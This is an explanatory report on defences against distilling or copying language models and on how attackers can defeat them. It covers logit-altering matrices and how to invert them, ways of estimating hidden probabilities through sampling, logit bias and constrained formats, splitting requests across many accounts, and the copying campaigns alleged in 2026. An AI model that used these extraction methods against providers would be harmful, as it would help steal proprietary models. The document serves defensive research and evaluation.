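Jandial and colleagues proposed a stronger defence, which uses one of the networks from their sequence as the teacher. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy to 73.2%, compared with 79.7% for a student of the Nasty Teacher, but it also reduced the teacher's own accuracy by another 1.3 points. They report results only for ordinary distillation, not for their own attacks.

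### Giving every image in a class the same scores

Ye and colleagues aim to make the teacher's probabilities no more useful than labels, not to mislead students. They call a classifier undistillable if no student trained on its probabilities beats the same student trained with label smoothing. This would hold if the classifier gave every image in a class the same probabilities, because a student could then learn nothing from them about how one image of a 2 differs from another.

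Their training method, CMIM, measures the remaining differences with the conditional mutual information I(X;Ŷ|Y), where Ŷ is a single label drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. I(X;Ŷ|Y) equals the average KL divergence between each image's probabilities and the average probabilities for its class. It is a different quantity from I(X;Z|Y) in the first section.

Suppose a classifier gives every picture of a 2 a probability of 0.9 of being a 2, but assigns the other 0.1 to "3" for half the pictures and to "7" for the rest. The class average is 0.9 for "2" and 0.05 each for "3" and "7", so each picture's divergence from the average is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05), or 0.1 bits. If the classifier assigned 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.1 to the second digit, the divergence would be 10⁻⁶ bits. I(X;Z|Y) is 1 bit in both cases, because the logit vector shows which half a picture belongs to, however small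 the difference.

A copier could magnify such tiny differences by raising the temperature, so Ye and colleagues add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty depends on the largest value of I(X;Ŷ|Y) over a range of temperatures, calculated separately for each class.

In tests of seven distillation methods on eight teacher-student pairs from three datasets, no student beat its label-smoothing baseline. The protected teachers were also slightly more accurate than ordinary ones, with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 reaching 78.7% instead of 77.8%. But the best student in each pair fell short of the baseline by only 0.03 to 0.25 points, and the paper classes a rival defence as distillable partly because one student exceeded its baseline by 0.02 points. Differences this small are weak grounds for deciding which models are undistillable.

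The definition also assumes that the copier has a correct label for every training image. A copier with unlabelled images could use the teacher's top predictions as labels, and CMIM makes those predictions slightly more accurate.

### A learned matrix for language models

Fang and colleagues leave the language model itself unchanged and multiply its logits by a matrix before returning them:

z′ = Mz, where M = E + AB

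E is the identity matrix, which leaves the logits unchanged, so the product AB contains all the alterations. A has 32 columns and a row for each token in the vocabulary, while B has 32 rows and a column for each token. B reduces the logits to 32 weighted sums, and A adds a mixture of those sums to each logit. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a full matrix would have about 23 billion entries, but A and B together have fewer than 10 million.

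A rank of 1 is enough to show the effect on the four logits from the first section, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B halves the first logit to get 2, and A subtracts that number from the second logit and adds it to the fourth. The altered logits are 4, 0, 1 and 2. The top choice is the same, but the second most likely and least likely outputs have swapped places.

Fang and colleagues train A and B with the loss

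L_M = L_CE + λ·cos(g, g′)

L_CE is minus the log of the probability that the altered logits give to the correct next token, so lowering it keeps the teacher accurate. The second term uses a surrogate student, a small open model that stands in for the copier's. The surrogate's gradient is g when it learns from the original logits and g′ when it learns from the altered ones. The cosine between g and g′ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lowering the cosine makes the altered logits push the student in a different direction from the originals.

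The surrogates were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and λ was 1. To save computation, the method compares gradients in only one layer of the surrogate. The published algorithm updates A and B but not the surrogate, so the gradients represent a student only at the start of distillation.

Training begins with B set to zero, so M is the identity and the cosine is 1. In the plotted example, the cosine hardly moved for 300 steps while L_CE fell. It then dropped quickly and settled near −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. Without L_CE, the teacher's accuracy collapsed. A higher rank or a larger λ strengthened the defence but could also make the teacher less accurate.

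### What the matrix costs each side

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as teachers. Besides distilling from a teacher, every student trained on correct written solutions, and the two losses had equal weight. The table shows accuracy after ordinary distillation with the KL divergence and the best result from four distillation methods.

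| Student | No logits | KL, normal | KL, altered | Best of four, normal | Best of four, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39% | 73.09% | 71.65% | 74.07% | 71.65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83% | 62.85% | 58.53% | 63.76% | 58.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.54% | 38.06% | 35.94% | 41.24% | 37.68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.85% | 46.25% | 42.91% | 48.14% | 42.91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.40% | 23.96% | 20.09% | 25.78% | 23.58% |

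The altered logits lowered accuracy in every comparison. Accuracy fell the most for Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method called AlphaNet, from 62.93% to 50.95%, well below the 58.83% that the same student reached without logits.

But the strongest Qwen student kept more than two-thirds of its gain from ordinary distillation, scoring 71.65% with altered logits and 68.39% without logits. Llama-3.2-3B had not gained from ordinary distillation, as it scored slightly lower with normal logits (46.25%) than without logits (46.85%).

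A copier who noticed that the logits were lowering a student's score would stop using them, so the defence can't really push a student below the score it gets without logits. If the copier keeps the best option in each row, the defence lowers the Qwen students' scores by between 2.4 and 4.9 points and the Llama students' by 1.3 and 0.4. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and the two Llama figures could easily be noise.

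The defence is also partly specific to the surrogate. When the copier's student was the surrogate itself, the average loss on GSM8K was 8.79 points, compared with 4.52 for other students from the same model family. Fang and colleagues didn't test students from different families, which a copier could use with one of the cross-tokeniser methods described earlier.

The losses were smaller on MMLU, between 1.3 and 4.0 points. Fang and colleagues think this is because its multiple-choice questions need less reasoning, so errors build up over fewer steps.

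On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the teacher's own accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. The paper calls this marginal, but the provider's customers lose 3.4 points of accuracy, which is more than the Qwen2.5-3B student gained from normal logits. That student scored 49.4% without logits and at most 52.6% with normal ones, a gain of 3.2 points. Normal logits helped the smallest student more, by up to 5 points. With 500 problems, all these differences are uncertain.

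### The matrix disguises information but doesn't remove it

Fang and colleagues present the matrix as a way to reduce I(X;Z|Y), the information that the logits carry about the prompt beyond the correct next token. They prove that no matrix can increase it:

I(X;Z|Y) ≥ I(X;Z′|Y)

They conclude that such matrices are always helpful in reducing the information. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The inequality also holds for M = E, which changes nothing. What matters is the gap between the two sides, and their proof shows what that gap is:

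I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z′|Y) + I(X;Z|Z′,Y)

The last term is what the original logits would add for someone who already has the altered ones. If the originals can be calculated from the altered logits, they add nothing, so the term is zero and the two sides are equal.

Fang and colleagues don't consider this possibility, but it follows from standard linear algebra that it is almost always the case. A matrix is invertible unless its determinant is exactly zero, and

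det(E + AB) = det(I + BA)

where I is the 32 × 32 identity matrix. At the start of training B is zero, so the determinant is 1. It is a polynomial in the entries of A and B, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. No term in the loss aims for that set, so training would reach it only by coincidence. Otherwise the original logits are z = M⁻¹z′, with

M⁻¹ = E − A(I + BA)⁻¹B

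In the four-output example, half the first altered logit is still 2, so adding 2 to the second logit and subtracting it from the fourth turns 4, 0, 1 and 2 back into 4, 2, 1 and 0. To destroy information, the matrix would have to merge two logits. It could, for instance, add the second logit to the fourth and replace the second with 0, which would make its determinant zero. Original pairs of 2 and 0 and of 1 and 1 would then both become 0 and 2, and nobody could tell which pair the teacher had produced.

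Even a matrix like this might remove no information from a real model's logits. The original logits are Wg(p), so the altered ones are MWg(p), and the defence is equivalent to replacing the last layer W with MW. The hidden vector g(p) has only a few thousand entries, so the more than 100,000 altered logits will normally still determine it. Logprobs omit a constant shared by all the logits, but this matters only if the new layer can raise every logit by the same amount.

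Fang and colleagues introduce L_CE to increase the information that the logits carry about the next token. They show that the cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty about the next token that remains once the logits are known, and the second is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the teacher's. An invertible matrix can't change the first term. L_CE can therefore only reduce the second, by making the softmax probabilities better reflect information that the logits already contained, while the gradient term makes the rest of that information harder for a student to use.

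However, a copier doesn't know M. Even if they did, reversing M would magnify rounding errors if M is close to a matrix that can't be inverted, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The student results show that the disguise works on students that learn from the altered logits without trying to correct them, but not how well it would work against someone trying to undo it.

If such a copier had saved full outputs from before the provider added the matrix, the copier could compare these with altered outputs for the same prompts. Both sets depend linearly on the same hidden vectors, so the copier could calculate a conversion between them from about as many pairs as the hidden vectors have dimensions. Without old outputs, the copier could give the student two output layers on top of the same network, train one to match the altered logits and the other to predict the correct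 answers, and discard the first after training. The student might then learn from the teacher's hidden vectors without adopting its misleading scores. Neither idea has published results for this defence.

The matrix is also unlikely to protect hidden prompts, because an inverter trained on altered outputs would have nearly the same information as the inverters described earlier.

### Testing a defence against copiers who adapt

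Fang and colleagues don't test an adaptive attacker in their appendices. They test the surrogates as students, remove L_CE and vary the weight α on the teacher's logits, and the defence works at each value of α they try, but they don't try to invert M. They also chose each student's training settings to work best with normal logits and then reused those settings with altered ones. This is risky, since a temperature outside the range tested for the Nasty Teacher was enough to undo most of its harm.

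Two papers from 2026 show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Both tested antidistillation sampling (ADS). ADS shifts a teacher's token probabilities towards tokens expected to harm a student, then samples text from the shifted probabilities, and the attacker sees only that text.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares a passive student, which treats all the teacher's answers equally, with one that gives more weight to useful ones. The second student makes no extra queries. It calculates a value v for each answer, which is high if training on the answer would also reduce the student's loss on a separate set of problems, and weights the answer in proportion to exp(ηv). With η = 0.5, an answer with a value of 2 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a value of 0.

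They also tested product of experts (PoE), a defence of their own that takes less compute. It averages the teacher's log probabilities with a small model's before sampling. The table shows results on GSM8K.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
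| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowers the teacher's score by 5 points and a passive student's by 23, but it lowers an adaptive student's by only about 5. The reweighting made no difference when the teacher was undefended, so the adaptive student's gain came from bypassing the defence and not from the extra problems it used. Allouah and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on the leakage, since a real copier could also ask new questions or rewrite the answers.

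The same idea should apply to altered logits. A copier who has correct answers can calculate the gradient from those answers alone, compare it with the gradient from the teacher's logits, and discard the logits where the two conflict. The learned matrix is designed to create such conflicts, which may make the worst positions easy to find.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, describes an attacker by the number of queries, the number of different prompts, and what the API allows and returns. Most earlier tests assumed that the attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Fang and colleagues added access to logprobs but otherwise made the same assumption.

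Libon and colleagues weakened ADS in three steps, using 5,231 GSM8K problems. Many of the defended teacher's answers contained long repetitions, and deleting these recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries. Asking a second time when the first answer was wrong restored nearly all the lost accuracy at the three weakest settings of the defence. Where the API let the copier choose the start of the answer, making every answer begin with the word "First" added about 5 more points. The second step works only if the copier can recognise a wrong answer, which is easy in school mathematics but not in most writing.

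Two queries per problem is a reasonable allowance, because a defence that makes the teacher less accurate also makes honest customers ask again. If a teacher were right 70% of the time on every problem, a customer would need 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer, and a copier could make as many attempts without standing out. Libon and colleagues call this allowance the matched-utility budget. They also recommend testing a defence behind the API that will be used and reporting results for several kinds of attacker. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), however, reports an attack that failed, in which rewording the answers with a paraphrasing model did not undo a defence that changes only the teacher's writing style.

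A fair test of the learned matrix M would therefore let the copier retune the student for altered logits, drop the logits or train on the teacher's text, and try to undo M. It would also cover APIs that round the logprobs or return only a few.

Allouah and colleagues argue that a test should also measure how much the defence slows the teacher down and whether its output remains useful to customers. Usefulness is the harder question for the matrix. Fang and colleagues measured accuracy with the model always choosing its most likely token, which shows that its top choices remain good. But a provider whose customers need only text can withhold the logprobs entirely. Returning altered logprobs makes sense only if customers can still use them, for example to judge the model's confidence or compare alternative answers. The defence changes the scores of the alternatives, and Fang and colleagues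 didn't measure how much this impairs those uses.

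## Limits on token probabilities in commercial APIs

Most large providers now withhold logprobs for their leading models instead of altering the values. The table shows six companies' rules in late 2026, as far as their documentation and support forums establish them.

| Provider | Date of the rule | Logprobs | Most alternatives per token | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Only with reasoning switched off, which the strongest models don't allow | 20 | Available on some models |
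| Google | 2026 | None from Gemini 3 models | 20 on older models | Unclear |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Request ignored in its OpenAI-compatible interface | None | Request ignored |
| xAI | October 2026 | Request ignored from Grok 4.20 onwards | 8 on older models | Unsupported |
| DeepSeek | November 2026 | Yes, for both the reasoning and the answer | 20 | Not listed |
| Mistral | January 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

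OpenAI ties logprobs to reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for logprobs only when the effort is "none", and the original GPT-5 models return an error when logprobs are requested. *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so customers can't get logprobs from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still have the setting.

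The documented rules don't always match what customers receive. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that GPT-5.2 had begun to reject requests it had accepted a few days earlier. Another got the sampled token's logprob from GPT-5.4 but an empty list of alternatives.

OpenAI has raised its cap on the number of top logprobs returned at each token position from 5, in its *Using logprobs* (2023), to 20, in its *Create chat completion*. However, fewer of its models now return any logprobs.

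Google's support for logprobs has varied across Gemini models. A developer using Gemini 1.5 wrote in *Get logprobs at output token level* that three requests had used up the daily allowance. In July 2025 Google officially launched logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and LangChain, a maker of developer tools, gives the range as 1 to 20 alternatives. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, then found that they worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Someone replied that this was intentional and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs, but the thread doesn't show whether that person works for Google.

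xAI's newer models ignore requests for logprobs without returning an error, according to xAI's *Chat Completions*. The API still has a field for the model's reasoning trace. If that field holds the full trace, results from Nie and colleagues suggest it would help someone copy the model more than logprobs would, since their student models gained far more from written solutions than from top-k scores. Anthropic's interface for requests written for OpenAI's API also ignores the logprobs and logit bias settings, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. It is less clear whether Mistral AI offers logprobs, but its API has returned an error for any unsupported setting since January 2024, so a developer can find out with one request.

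DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* is the least restrictive of the six, offering 20 alternatives for each token of both the model's reasoning and its answer. A test feature also lets the caller write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. If the two features work together, a caller could obtain the top 20 probabilities at any point in any text, with one request per position. This would suit the earlier training method that assigns the missing probability to the known next token.

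None of these documents gives copying as the reason for withholding logprobs. OpenAI's rule also removes the temperature setting, so it may have more to do with how reasoning models work than with security.

API limits don't apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They have the weights and can read the full vector of logits before the softmax. A developer who publishes weights can restrict distillation only through the licence. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, so for those its API's cap of 20 token probabilities per position protects very little.

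### Estimating probabilities from text alone

As the first section explained, a caller can estimate hidden probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the results. Suppose a token has probability p and the caller draws n answers. The share of answers that contain the token estimates p, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

ε = √((1−p)/(pn))

Solving for n gives the number of samples needed:

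n = (1−p)/(pε²)

The table uses a relative error of 10%. OpenAI's interface allows up to 128 answers per request on models that support the setting, while Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface allows only one.

| Token's probability | Samples needed | Requests at 128 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 78 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 781 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | 7,812 |
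| 0.000001 | About 100 million | About 781,000 |

About a third of these estimates would still be wrong by more than 10%. Getting 95% of them within 10% would take nearly four times as many samples.

A caller can use the same samples to estimate every token's probability, so the number needed depends on the rarest token the caller cares about. With 100 draws from the four-output example in the first section, the relative errors for the four outputs are 5%, 28%, 48% and 80%. With 9,900 draws, a caller can estimate the probability of every token above 0.01 to within about 10%. A token with a probability of 0.0001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in those draws, and a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are rarer still. Anyone willing to pay for a few thousand answers can therefore estimate the probabilities of the leading tokens from text alone, but the tail of the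 distribution stays hidden in practice.

How much these limits matter depends on the attack. Recovering the last layer takes accurate logits for thousands of tokens, most of them rare, and the best prompt inverters also rely on the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Estimating these by sampling would take far too many draws. Distillation needs far fewer. In experiments by Anshumann and colleagues, a student trained on about 12 draws per position did as well as one trained on the full distribution.

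Morris and colleagues pointed out that always returning the most likely token would prevent this kind of counting. Some providers have done the opposite. Anthropic, for example, rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, so repeated requests give new random draws.

Another setting, top_p, can hide the tail completely. It limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. In the four-output example, the first two outputs have a combined probability of 0.943. With top_p at 0.95, the model could also produce the third but never the fourth, however many answers the caller requested. DeepSeek fixes top_p at 0.95 for its V4 Pro model when the model reasons with tools enabled. Few customers would miss the rarest 5%, so any API that returns only text could protect the tail by fixing top_p.

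### Showing fewer alternatives

A smaller k hides the middle of the distribution but leaves the top visible. In the four-output example, showing one, two or three outputs hides 0.17, 0.06 or 0.02 of the probability, respectively. A copier loses some detail about plausible alternatives but can recover part of it by sampling.

A cap of 20 logprobs per position is enough to stop a caller from solving for the model's last layer from the logprobs alone, provided that the caller can't choose which tokens appear. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, each new position in a text has its own hidden vector, which adds 4,096 unknown numbers, but the API returns at most 20 measurements. The gap between unknowns and measurements grows with every request, so many different layers would fit everything the API had returned. Attacks that start from other knowledge, such as the weights of a related open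 model, remain possible.

Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to choose which tokens the API returned, so lowering the cap k would not have stopped them. The difference between xAI's old cap of 8 and DeepSeek's 20 also hardly matters for this attack, since both are far below the hidden size of any large model.

### Rounding

Rounding logprobs preserves information about unlikely tokens that rounding probabilities would destroy. Rounded to two decimal places, the example's probabilities remain usable at 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, but any probability below 0.005 becomes zero. Rounding a logprob to two decimal places changes the corresponding probability by at most about 0.5% of its value, however small it is. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 with the same accuracy by sampling would take about 1.2 billion draws.

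Rounding logprobs more coarsely harms honest users before it hides the tail of the distribution. If an API rounded them to whole numbers, every token with a probability above 0.61 would have a logprob of 0 and look certain, but the caller could still distinguish a token with a probability of 0.0001 (logprob −9) from one with 0.00001 (logprob −12). A provider that wants to hide the tail and keep confidence scores useful should therefore round the probabilities instead.

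Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested rounded probabilities in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their attack treated each answer from a simple softmax classifier as an equation and solved for the classifier's parameters. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the predicted labels. Rounding was a better defense for some decision trees, where the attack used the exact confidence score to tell one branch from another.

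These classifiers had far fewer outputs than a language model, so rounding to two decimals preserved most of their scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same rounding would set nearly every probability to zero and defeat any attack that needs the probabilities of unlikely tokens. It would do little to prevent distillation, which can use the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Rounding logprobs to two decimals may not hide the number format that Zhang and colleagues detected from 20 logprobs. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the gaps between logits in that range are multiples of 0.125. This pattern would still be visible after rounding.

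### Adding noise

If an API adds random noise to its logprobs, a caller can remove most of it by averaging repeated requests for the same prompt. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 requests reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.01. A provider can prevent this by calculating the noise from the prompt, so that repeated requests return the same noisy values. But a student model trains on many different prompts, and noise with a mean of zero largely cancels across them.

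*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes a defence that adds noise in a deliberate direction, changing each set of probabilities so that the copier's gradient points as far as possible from the correct one, within a limit on the size of the change. The paper reports that this increased the copier's error rate by a factor of up to 85, with minimal impact on honest users, whereas truncating the predictions was ineffective. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the factor of 85 must come from a task on which the copier's error was below 1.2% without the defence, and it is little guide to the effect on harder tasks.

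A copier may also try to undo the changes before training. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that existing perturbation defences couldn't effectively withstand attackers who adapt in this way. Its method chooses changes that leave little information about the original probabilities, and the paper reports better protection with less loss of usefulness. Both papers studied classifiers. The previous section's learned matrix for language models serves the same purpose as the 2020 defence.

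### Restricting logit bias

Since 2024, OpenAI has returned logprobs calculated before any bias is applied, which blocks the methods in Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*. With that change alone, a caller could still use a large bias to force a rare token into the answer and then read that token's original logprob. The documented API prevents this by returning −9999.0 for any token outside the 20 most likely, so the caller learns only that the token ranked below the top 20.

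Logit bias is dangerous even without logprobs, because the search described earlier needs only the chosen token and is far more precise than counting. Removing the setting, as xAI has done, is safer than blocking its use with logprobs.

Other features may partly substitute for token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers require answers in a fixed format, which can include a list of permitted values. Suppose a caller permits only two tokens, which would have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 in an unrestricted answer. If the provider enforces the format by discarding all other tokens and rescaling, the rarer one will appear in about one in 11 answers. The caller could then estimate the ratio between the two probabilities to within 10% from around 1,200 samples.

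A caller could chain such comparisons, from the most likely token to one with a probability of 0.1, then to 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Errors build up along the chain, so the error in each of the four comparisons must be kept to about 5%, which takes roughly 4,800 samples. The total is about 19,000 samples, compared with a million for measuring the last token's probability directly. This calculation assumes that the required format doesn't change the probabilities. However, the format may become part of the model's context, and providers may enforce it in other ways, so the method could give misleading results.

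### Limiting the number of requests

A rate limit, such as the daily allowance for logprobs on Gemini 1.5, slows the collection of many answers but removes no information from each one. Its effect depends on how many requests an attack needs. Recovering the last layer of even a small OpenAI model took millions of queries, while the student that learned to write adverts for Gibble trained on only 5,000 answers. A limit strict enough to protect the last layer could still allow distillation on that scale.

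A separate allowance for logprobs also doesn't limit text distillation, which doesn't use them. An attacker who wants logprobs can stay under the limit by dividing requests among many accounts, while an honest customer with one account can't. A university group that scores 10,000 test questions from one account could look more suspicious than a copier who sends 100 requests from each of 100 accounts.

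### What honest users lose

When Google launched logprobs, its announcement, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), presented them as a way to see the probabilities the model assigned to its chosen token and the main alternatives, and to build more reliable applications.

The simplest use of logprobs is measuring confidence. A company that sorts customer messages might let the model handle those it classifies with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a person. This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that classifications made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. With logprobs, the company can check calibration on old messages and then read the confidence from a single answer. With text alone, estimating a confidence of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 requires sampling 64 answers per message. The company could ask the model to state its confidence, but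 that figure may not match the token probabilities and would also need a calibration check.

The loss is smaller for reasoning models, because their token probabilities can be misleading. Suppose a model reasons its way to answer A in 70% of attempts and to answer B in the other 30%, and each time gives its final answer a probability of 0.99. A customer who saw a single attempt that ended in A would infer 99% confidence, although the model reaches A only 70% of the time. The customer could estimate the 70% figure by repeating the question, but not from the final answer's logprobs. The logprobs of the reasoning might show where an attempt could have gone the other way, but of the six providers, only DeepSeek documents access to them.

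Researchers who evaluate models also lose precision without token probabilities. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question of a 500-question multiple-choice test, sampling one answer per question gives a score with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points from the random draws alone. Reading the probability of the correct option removes this error, so the same test can detect smaller differences between models. Perplexity can't be calculated from sampled answers in practice, because estimating the probabilities of most tokens in the test text would take too many draws.

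Much of the safety research described in earlier sections, including the tests for memorised training data, also depends on token probabilities. Chaudhari and colleagues searched a teacher's probabilities for a planted brand name, but a team distilling from a commercial model can't do this if the API returns only text. Hiding the probabilities to protect the provider from its customers therefore also makes it harder for those customers to detect faults in the model.

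Independent auditors have a similar problem when a provider changes a model without announcing it. If the probability of a certain token moves from 0.50 to 0.52, an auditor can see the change at once by comparing logprobs from before and after, although these also vary slightly between machines. With text alone, the auditor would need about 5,000 samples from each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. Providers can offer a simpler signal, such as a code that changes with the system's configuration. OpenAI has such a code but now marks it as deprecated, and auditors would in any case have to trust the provider to update it honestly.

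### Graded access

Several researchers have proposed giving different people different levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. It classes token probabilities as "grey-box" access, between text alone and full access to the weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests that developers could provide this access through a special API for approved researchers.

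Such schemes depend on choosing the right people. An approved user can leak data or share their access, and a provider that selects its own auditors can exclude critics.

A provider could also limit access according to its purpose. Sorting messages, for example, requires only the probabilities of a few permitted labels at one position in the answer. If the API returned only those, someone copying the model would get one position per request instead of the thousand or so in a long answer. The restriction would fail if the caller could supply the beginning of the answer and move that position through a text one token at a time, as DeepSeek's test feature might allow. It would also rule out uses such as calculating perplexity, which require probabilities at every position.

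The API could report general uncertainty by returning the entropy of each distribution. In the four-output example this is 0.86 bits, which indicates some uncertainty but doesn't identify the alternatives. A customer could use it to flag uncertain passages, and a student model would learn much less from it than from 20 named tokens with their probabilities. An auditor looking for a brand name or a memorised record would still need the fuller scores.

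## The copying campaigns reported in 2026

Hiding logits gives little protection if a copier can collect enough text. In the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, students learned far more from the teacher's written solutions than from its top-k scores. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese AI companies of collecting text from their models on a large scale to train competing ones. The accusers hold most of the evidence and have a commercial interest in the outcome. The methods they describe all rely on ordinary answers or the models' hidden reasoning rather than on logits.

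### Claims and denials

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic claimed that three companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers. It says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

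| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

A copier without access to logits can still get a numerical signal by having a stronger model grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. The Frontier Model Forum adds that copiers may ask the stronger model to explain its grading in full, which reveals how it finds errors and weighs different qualities of an answer.

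Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the logprobs setting. If Anthropic's figures are right, these companies thought text alone was worth millions of requests. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of similar copying in June, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that in September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own and trained on the exchanges. It accused DeepSeek of similar forwarding. It also alleged that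 SenseTime had used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so account bans can't stop it directly.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said the campaign began in early July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI found related prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. It attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

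Google has reported or detected similar efforts, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't accuse Moonshot of copying his company's models at the time and said only that it was "too early" to judge. The denial came before the September reports, so it doesn't address their specific claims about accounts and forwarded questions.

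These figures also show why limiting requests per account would achieve little. Anthropic says Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six a day per account. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI logged averaged about four per user over two days. Many honest customers send more than that. Forwarded questions are also harder to detect by their content than the repetitive prompts Anthropic described in February, because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

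### What the evidence supports

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February report with high confidence. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. Outsiders can't check the metadata. Even if accurate, the metadata is better evidence of who sent the requests than of how they used the answers. A company might train on the answers, use them to compare its own model with Claude, or pass them to customers.

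Comparing the models themselves could provide independent evidence. The Indian Express describes a study by researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations, who tested open-weight models on 90 questions. For some prompts, Kimi K3's output closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, didn't show this similarity to the Claude model. The researchers said the work "cannot causally establish distillation". The result makes distillation more plausible, but similar wording could also have other causes, such as shared training data.

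It is also unclear how much any copying contributed to the accused companies' models. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and cites this as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies, yet its models are among China's most powerful. He suggests its use of Claude may have been closer to common industry practice. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil from each other.

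However, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. In 2023, the Stanford Alpaca project trained a useful instruction-following model on 52,000 examples written by GPT-3.5, about a third of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Anthropic's count also includes only the requests to Claude that it detected.

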